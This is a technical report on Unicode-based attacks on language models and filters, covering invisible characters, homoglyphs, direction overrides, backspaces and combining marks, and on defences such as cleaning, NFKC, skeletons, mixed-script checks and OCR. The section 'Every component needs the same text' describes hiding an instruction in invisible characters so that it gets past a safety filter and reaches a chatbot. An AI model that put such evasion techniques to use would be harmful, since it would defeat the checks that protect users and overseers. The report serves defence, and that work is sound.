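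Z-WASP met all four conditions. The characters stayed intact in email, remained hidden and got past Microsoft's checks. A visible misspelling would have been a poor substitute because it could have broken the link or alerted the reader. However, the technique attacked ordinary link-detection software, not a language model.

Other cases involve different characters. LevelBlue describes spam links broken up by byte order marks, which normally indicate the start of a Unicode text and are invisible elsewhere. In *Bug 7844*, developers of the free spam filter SpamAssassin discussed real spam from 2020 with subject lines in mathematical letters. These resemble ordinary letters but often look like a different font, so people could read the subject lines but might notice the disguise. Broadcom's *Prevent Bitcoin spam with Email Security.cloud* tells customers how to detect words that mix Latin and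 Cyrillic letters, together with words about cryptocurrency. Broadcom probably published this rule because it had seen homoglyphs in bitcoin scams, but the page gives no figures.

A demonstration is weaker evidence than any of these. In 2012, for instance, SpamAssassin's *Spam filter bypass using homograph letters* included two copies of one spam email, and the filter caught only the copy without homoglyphs. This showed that the trick worked, but not that spammers used it. The 2026 study of text messages has the same limitation, because its researchers sent all the altered spam themselves. It confirms that the weakness still exists, but the most recent dated case of criminal use above is from 2020.

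For translation and search, Boucher relies on experiments and invented scenarios, such as the drug seller and the government that incites violence, rather than real incidents. For slowing down models, Boucher suggests only that an attack on a text service "may be feasible". Real cases may exist, but these arguments do not depend on them.

### What vendors changed

Boucher told the companies behind the vulnerable language models about the problem and proposed defences. More than two years later, almost nothing had changed except at Google Translate. It had apparently become resistant to homoglyphs and invisible characters but not to direction controls, so the reversed account number could still have caused trouble there.

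Google's search engine seems to have changed too. Before the disclosure, a search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same query with 250 zero-width joiners added returned none. In the 2023 tests by Boucher and colleagues, joiners barely affected Google's results. Those tests put at most nine joiners into an ordinary web query, so they did not exactly repeat the original experiment, and the disclosure may not have prompted the change. Any fix was narrow, since zero-width spaces still hid every page in the same tests.

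Software companies responded much faster when Boucher and others showed that direction controls could hide malicious instructions in program code. After 99 days of coordinated warnings, the code-sharing site GitHub added a warning banner, the editor Visual Studio Code began to display the controls, and the Rust compiler began to warn about them. But Oracle closed the report about Java as "Not a Bug", because the deception affects code reviewers and Oracle does not make code review tools.

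Boucher offers several reasons for the difference. Retraining a large model takes time and money, data scientists are less used to releasing urgent fixes than programmers, and security teams and machine-learning teams can each expect the other to act. The press also paid more attention to the attack on code. The first reason is the least convincing, because one proposed defence cleans the text before it reaches the model and requires no retraining.

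Pressure from real attacks may matter more than warnings from researchers. Microsoft repaired its email service within two months when criminals were using zero-width characters against its customers. Five days after that fix, the free spam filter Rspamd extended a check for zero-width spaces to cover non-joiners (Stakhov, 2019, *commit d43bc62*), and two days later it began to normalize zero-width spaces in links (Stakhov, 2019, *commit 8a4c5ca*). By contrast, Salman and colleagues received no reply when they warned the makers of the apps and services they had tested, six months before publication.

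### Are the attacks rare or just hard to see?

A sceptic can point out that few incidents are known, that the characters are easy to remove and that simpler tricks are available. The email cases support much of this. LevelBlue calls the byte order marks "trivially easy to detect" because they hardly ever belong in the middle of a link, so adding them may make a spam email easier to catch. The results for text messages also show that a plain space can produce most of the effect.

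Other characters are harder to clean. In 2022, Rspamd's developers had to correct a false alarm caused by the joiners in emoji (Stakhov, 2022, *commit e5328bd*). Homoglyphs are harder still, because they are real letters. The sceptic who calls cleaning easy also assumes that operators do it, but the apps in the 2026 study evidently did not do it well enough.

The usual reply to the first point is that successful attacks leave few traces. A filter does not record the messages it fails to recognize, and a person who receives a bad translation will probably blame the translator. On this view, known incidents undercount the attacks. This can explain the lack of evidence, but it isn't evidence that attacks are frequent, because someone could make the same reply if there were none.

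Companies could count these attacks, because the characters remain in any stored copy of the text. An email provider or a social network could search its archives for zero-width characters inside English words or words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters, then examine a sample to separate attacks from accidents. A translation service that deletes its customers' texts would have to count the attacks as the texts arrive.

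## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Cleaning the text before a model receives it can stop invisible characters, reorderings and deletions, and it takes very little computing time. Homoglyphs are harder to stop, because a rule that replaces every lookalike also damages genuine Russian and Greek text. The table shows how each defence affects each class of change.

| Defence | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs | Reorderings | Deletions | What it can damage |
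|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete invisible and control characters | stops | no effect | letters stay in the wrong order | extra letters stay | Persian, Indic scripts, emoji |
| Restore the displayed order | no effect | no effect | stops | stops, if the reader's screen hides the letters | Arabic and Hebrew, if applied to everything |
| NFKC normalization | no effect | merges styled letters only | no effect | no effect | fractions, powers |
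| Compare skeletons | stops | stops listed pairs | stops | no effect | little, but gives false matches |
| Check for mixed alphabets | no effect | finds words that mix alphabets | no effect | no effect | some names and brands |
| Draw the text and read the picture | stops | stops most | stops, after restoring the order | stops, after applying the backspaces | some normal text |

### Deleting invisible characters

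In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting a standard set of invisible characters, because few language tasks depend on them. This works very well in English. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tests the defence on detectors of AI-written text. When zero-width characters were added to human-written texts, one detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of them as AI-written. Cleaning the texts reduced the rate to 1.0%, and 97% of the altered documents then matched the originals byte for byte. The cleaning also replaced some lookalike characters and applied NFKC normalisation, which probably explains most of the 3% that didn't match.

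Other languages lose more. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives three examples:

- In Persian, one string of six letters means "names of". With a non-joiner before the last two letters, it means "a letter".
- In Malayalam, a language of southern India, the word for "eyewitness" is wrong without its non-joiner.
- In Sinhala, the name "Sri Lanka" contains a joiner and looks unacceptable without it.

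Deleting zero-width joiners also breaks some emoji. For example, the emoji of a woman at a computer consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop, and without the joiner it displays as a woman next to a laptop.

A program can avoid most of this harm by checking the neighbouring characters. The consortium's rule for names such as web addresses keeps a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise join, as in Persian. In Indic scripts, it keeps joiners and non-joiners only in certain consonant groups. English letters never meet these conditions, so the rule removes both characters from English words. Emoji need a separate exception, and the rule works less well in Tamil, where most of the sequences it permits look the same with or without the joiner.

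The zero-width space needs care in Thai and Khmer, where it marks possible line breaks. Boucher and colleagues advise developers to add such characters to the tokenizer's vocabulary if an application has to keep them. This avoids unknown tokens, but the model still has to learn that the characters usually mean nothing.

### Restoring what the reader sees

A program should apply direction controls before deleting them. In the payment example, the stored text contains a right-to-left override followed by 4321, which displays as 1234. Deleting the override immediately would leave 4321, so the program should first use Unicode's display-order rules to reorder the digits and store them as 1234. It can then safely delete the override.

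A program that stored all characters in their screen order from left to right would reverse every Arabic word. It is therefore safer to resolve only directional overrides, which force a direction on characters and have few uses in ordinary writing.

Boucher and colleagues also suggest changing the display instead of the text. If a translation website removes direction controls from its input box, the customer sees 4321, which is what the model receives. This requires almost no resources, but it helps only if the customer looks again after pasting, and it can disturb the layout of genuine text mixing English and Arabic.

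To defend against deletion characters, a program can remove each backspace together with the character before it, so that *caxt* with a backspace after the *x* becomes *cat*. The result matches what readers see only if their screens also hide the *x*, and most browsers show it. Someone could therefore post an insult followed by enough backspaces to erase it, and the filter would receive nothing while readers still saw the insult. Boucher and colleagues suspect that few applications need to accept deletion characters, so a website can refuse them.

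### What normalization merges

Unicode defines four normalization forms. NFC and NFD merge only character sequences that the Unicode Consortium considers fully equivalent, such as the two ways to store Ü. NFC stores a letter and its accent as one code point where possible, and NFD stores them separately. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also merge compatibility variants, such as bold mathematical letters. The Consortium recommends NFC or NFD for testing whether two strings are equal, and NFKC or NFKD for looser matching.

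| Text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| U and a separate code point for the two dots | Ü | Ü |
| 𝐜𝐚𝐭, in mathematical bold | unchanged | cat |
| ｃａｔ, in full-width letters | unchanged | cat |
| *cat* with a Cyrillic а | unchanged | unchanged |
| *cat* with a zero-width space | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2½ | unchanged | 21⁄2 |
| 10² | unchanged | 102 |

NFKC would have converted the mathematical letters in the 2020 spam to ordinary letters, but it doesn't change the Cyrillic а because that is a separate letter. In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that NFKC removed 96% of compatibility variants but kept 93% of lookalikes from other scripts. It missed some variants because the Python library they used had Unicode data from 2021, which lacked newer characters, so operators need to keep such libraries up to date.

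The last two rows show that NFKC can change the value of a number. It turns 2½ into 21⁄2, which looks like twenty-one halves, and 10² into 102. Such errors could be dangerous in a medicine dose, so a translation service should apply NFKC only to letters, or use NFC instead.

### Skeletons and tables of lookalikes

*Unicode Security Mechanisms*, also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, provides a way to find the lookalikes that NFKC misses. Its table of confusable characters gives each one a prototype, a character or short sequence that stands for everything with that shape. A program then computes a string's skeleton:

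1. Put the characters in displayed order.
2. Apply NFD.
3. Delete the characters that Unicode classes as ignorable in display, which include zero-width characters and variation selectors.
4. Replace every remaining character with its prototype.
5. Apply NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. *Paypal* has the same skeleton whether it is written with a Latin or a Cyrillic а, so a program that compares skeletons detects the match. Backspace is not in the ignorable class, so converting a string to its skeleton doesn't undo deletions made with backspace.

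A skeleton is a poor replacement for the text. The table turns *m* into *rn* and the digit 1 into *l*, so "modern 1" becomes "rnodern l". This is harmless when comparing two strings, because both go through the same steps, but the Unicode Consortium warns that skeletons are not meant for display. They would also be bad input for a translation system.

Developers who want to repair text often use a shorter table than Unicode's full list. *Attacking Only Half the Data* compares the full list with a hand-picked table of 47 pairs. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, and the short table removed only 61.8%. But the full list also changed 15% of clean documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and increased false accusations against human writers for four of nine detectors. The short table increased them for none of the nine.

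Cleaning left 38% of homoglyphs in place, so the paper's conclusion that it removes these attacks entirely is too strong for homoglyphs. The detectors still mostly recovered, reaching 86% to 104% of their normal detection level in the main homoglyph test. A toxicity filter might recover less well, because one remaining homoglyph can hide an insult.

Replacing lookalike characters with Latin letters can damage text in other alphabets, even when the replacement table is short. The Russian word *сор*, meaning "litter", becomes the Latin *cop*. *Нос*, meaning "nose", becomes a Cyrillic *н* followed by Latin *oc*, a mixture that may not have appeared in a Russian model's training data. In Greek words, every omicron would become a Latin *o*.

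The order of the steps also affects the result. In *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, the developer paultendo reports that NFKC and the confusables table convert 31 characters differently. For example, the old "long s", ſ, looks like an f but means an s. NFKC turns *ſteve* into *steve*, while the confusables table turns it into the "skeleton" *fteve*. A website that compared only skeletons would therefore miss the clash between a new username *ſteve* and an existing *steve*.

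### Checking for mixed alphabets

To avoid damaging genuine Russian, a program can replace lookalike letters only in words that mix alphabets. It would correct *paypal* if one "a" were Cyrillic, but leave the Russian word *сор* unchanged. The program should check each word separately, because an English sentence may quote a Russian name.

The Unicode Consortium defines such a check by listing the scripts to which each character can belong. A word passes if at least one script is common to all its characters. Digits and mathematical letters can belong to any script. The results for words that look like *circle* show the limits:

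| Characters used | Result |
|---|---|
| All Latin | passes |
| Latin and Cyrillic | fails |
| All Cyrillic lookalikes | passes |
| Latin, with the digit 1 for *l* | passes |
| Mathematical letters | passes |

NFKC converts the mathematical letters to ordinary ones. The all-Cyrillic word is harder to detect because its letters all come from one script. The consortium describes a test for such words but warns that it flags many legitimate ones. It suggests using context. For example, an all-Cyrillic "circle" is suspicious in a .com address but normal in one that ends in the Cyrillic .рф. In ordinary text, a program could check the language of the surrounding sentence.

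The check also raises false alarms. The consortium's examples of mixed names include "Toys-Я-Us". Some languages, such as Uzbek, use both Latin and Cyrillic, and software that reads scanned pages can confuse the two scripts. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) counts 359 homoglyph errors of this kind in its test set. A system that rejected every mixed word would reject such documents even though nobody had tampered with them.

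### What survives in 40 languages

Nemecek and colleagues tested these steps on 1,012 translated sentences in each of 40 language varieties, written in 24 scripts. They were studying watermarks, which hide a signal in homoglyphs and invisible characters, but attackers use the same characters. They measured capacity, the average number of hidden bits per character. A character with *k* interchangeable forms carries log₂ *k* bits, so one with four forms carries two.

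| Step | Average capacity left |
|---|---|
| NFC | 99% |
| Mixed-script check | 93% |
| NFKC | 83% |
| Replacing lookalikes with their prototypes | 68% |
| NFC and deleting zero-width characters | 51% |

When the researchers combined skeletons, NFKC-style merging and merging different spaces, their detector did no better than guessing in any of the languages. The combination is therefore very effective for comparing texts.

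The percentages for single steps don't measure safety directly. Suppose a letter has 16 forms: the plain one, 14 styled variants and a Cyrillic lookalike. NFKC merges the 14 variants with the plain letter, which leaves two forms and cuts capacity from four bits to one. An attacker needs only one lookalike and can still use the Cyrillic letter.

The steps also protect some languages better than others. The mixed-script check left 94% to 98% of homoglyph capacity in Latin, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, but about 65% in South and South-East Asian scripts. It misses the many styled variants of English letters but catches most lookalikes for Bengali letters, because they come from related scripts. NFKC did the opposite, leaving 55% to 61% for languages in Latin script and 77% to 91% for the South and South-East Asian ones. An operator who tests a cleaning program only on English could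 easily choose the wrong steps for Bengali.

### Drawing the text and reading it back

A program can defend a model without a list of dangerous characters by drawing the text as an image, reading it with optical character recognition (OCR) and giving the model the result. Boucher and colleagues tried this on the altered sentences from their Fairseq translation test, 500 for each class of attack. It stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs.

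The program that drew the text for OCR resolved direction controls and backspaces first, so that step, rather than OCR, handled reorderings and deletions. Deleting the invisible characters would have worked as well as OCR. OCR therefore adds protection mainly against homoglyphs, the only class of change it did not fully stop.

The OCR defence lowered the BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the program sometimes misread normal words. If this is a relative fall from the model's usual score of about 35, the new score is about 33. The figure doesn't measure how often the program misread an amount or a date.

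Boucher and colleagues do not report how much running time OCR adds, so operators will have to measure it on their own hardware. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) calls OCR compute-intensive, whereas *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, describes the time its character cleaning takes as negligible. If a translation takes 100 milliseconds and OCR adds 150, customers wait 2.5 times as long. A long text also has to be divided into several images, and a badly placed cut can split a word.

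OCR also has a problem with mixed alphabets. A picture of an *a* doesn't show whether the letter is Latin or Cyrillic, so the OCR program has to infer the alphabet from context, and mistakes at this step can cause the Uzbek errors. A program that recognizes only Latin letters avoids the problem in English text but can't read a Russian quotation in it.

### Accents defeat the image defence

*When Vision Fails* describes an attack on systems that read pictures. The attack adds accents and other small marks to letters, using Unicode characters that attach to the character before them. The researchers used differential evolution to search for the most harmful marks, and tested up to five per text.

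| System | Measure | No added marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-French translator behind OCR | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| IBM's toxicity classifier behind OCR | % correct | 87.6 | 31.8 |
| German-to-English translator that takes pictures as input | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| CANINE, a model that reads code points, answering questions | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

The marks are visible, so this attack suits abuse better than fraud. In a survey of 194 people, between 93.3% and 97.9% retyped the example sentences correctly. This shows that the text was readable, but not that the marks went unnoticed.

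Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting the combining marks before rendering the text. This does little harm to an English toxicity filter, but accents can distinguish words in other languages, such as the French *pêcheur* (fisherman) and *pécheur* (sinner). Applying NFC first keeps ordinary French accents, because it combines each letter and its accent into a single code point. It also keeps any added accent that forms such a letter. Yoruba would still lose some tone marks, because Unicode has no single code point for several of its letters. Where accents matter, the researchers suggest training on altered examples instead.

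### Models that read bytes or pictures

A model that reads bytes has no unknown tokens, but lookalike letters are still encoded differently. The Latin a is byte 97 and the Cyrillic а is bytes 208 and 176. These numbers don't show that the letters look alike, so the model has to learn this from texts in which people used one for the other.

A byte-level model can learn some of the resemblances between characters. Seth and colleagues trained one, ByT5, to compare an altered word with the original and judge whether people could still read it. Its F1 score was 0.89, against 0.91 for a model that saw pictures of the words. Answering "legible" every time would score about 0.81, so both results are less impressive than they look. The November 2026 Uzbek study also uses ByT5, to correct homoglyph errors that dictionary checks miss. Both studies trained ByT5 specifically on lookalikes, so they don't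 show that an ordinary byte-level translator or filter would handle them correctly.

Models that take pictures as input offer a firmer guarantee. If two strings produce exactly the same picture, the model gives the same answer, even if the stored characters differ. This holds only if the program draws the text as the reader's screen does, handling backspaces the same way and using a font that makes the same letters look identical. The guarantee doesn't cover homoglyphs that differ by a few pixels.

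### Certified guarantees

Tests show that known attacks fail, but a certificate proves that no attack within a limit can succeed. With *d* for edit distance, a classifier *f* is certified for a text *x* up to *k* edits if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) whenever *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *k*.

One method makes many copies of the text, randomly deletes most characters from each and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. Suppose the program deletes each character with probability *r*, and copies of the original text get the right label with probability *p*. If an attacker adds *k* characters, a copy loses all of them with probability *r*ᵏ and is then just like a copy of the original. The right label therefore wins if

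*p* × *r*ᵏ > 1/2.

With *r* = 0.9 and five added characters, *r*ᵏ is 0.59, so *p* has to be above 0.85. With seven added characters, *r*ᵏ is 0.48 and no classifier can meet the condition. A single reordering adds ten characters, so this certificate could not cover it. The classifier also has to work with nine tenths of the text missing, which rules out translation. The vote may need hundreds of runs.

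Cleaning can give a stronger guarantee than a certificate. If the cleaning program turns the altered text and the original into the same string, any model that reads the cleaned text will give the same output for both, whether the attacker added one zero-width space or a thousand. Certificates are therefore most useful for changes that cleaning misses, such as misspellings and homoglyphs that are not on the program's list. The studies of translation, moderation and search discussed so far did not test certified models, so the value of certificates against these attacks is unknown.

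### Clean, warn or reject?

The best response depends on who will read the text and whether they can fix it.

| | Translation | Moderation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | lightly, keeping genuine characters | thoroughly, in a copy for the filter | pages and queries alike |
| Warn | the customer, if a number or name changes | the moderator | the searcher |
| Reject | rarely | comments with backspaces | almost never |

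A translation system should change the input text as little as possible, because losing a joiner or fraction can alter the meaning. Silently cleaning the text would correct the account number to 1234 but hide the sign of fraud. A warning that the stored and displayed numbers differ would alert the customer. Rejecting the text would leave an innocent customer without a translation.

A toxicity filter can clean text more thoroughly because nobody reads the copy it scores. It can strip accents and replace lookalike characters in one copy, lightly clean another, and use the higher of the two scores. The lightly cleaned copy protects against mistakes such as turning Russian into a mix of alphabets. Scoring both doubles the computation and adds some false alarms. Warning the author is risky because an abuser then learns which trick to change.

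For search, cleaning both the query and the indexed pages defeats the drug-name fraud, because the copied name then matches genuine medical websites. The engine can also display a notice that the query contained hidden characters, with an option to search for the exact text. Skeletons can help with matching, but they would return English pages about a *cop* to a Russian who searched for *сор*, so the engine should use them only for suspicious words, such as those that mix alphabets.

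### Every component needs the same text

Cleaning can fail if two parts of a system do it differently. Suppose a BERT-based safety filter checks messages for a chatbot that uses a byte-level tokenizer. The filter's tokenizer deletes an instruction written in invisible characters, so the filter checks and approves only the rest, but the chatbot receives the instruction too. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends testing that the safety filter and the main model handle invisible characters the same way. It also recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned text and raising an alert if control or format characters are missing.

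The simplest design cleans the text once, when it arrives, and passes the result to every component. A forum should also publish the cleaned version, so that readers see the text that passed the filter and the translator doesn't receive the hidden characters later. If the filter needs a more thoroughly cleaned copy, the program should make it from the published version.

A search engine has to clean both its pages and its queries, because cleaning only the pages would still make it fail on a copied drug name. It also has to use the same version of the rules for both. The Unicode Consortium warns that skeletons can change between versions of Unicode, so an engine that stores them has to recompute them after an update.

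*DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that cleaning text helped when the detector was in use, but that cleaning its training texts removed the altered examples it could learn from. The final detector therefore trains on raw text and cleans only the text it has to judge.
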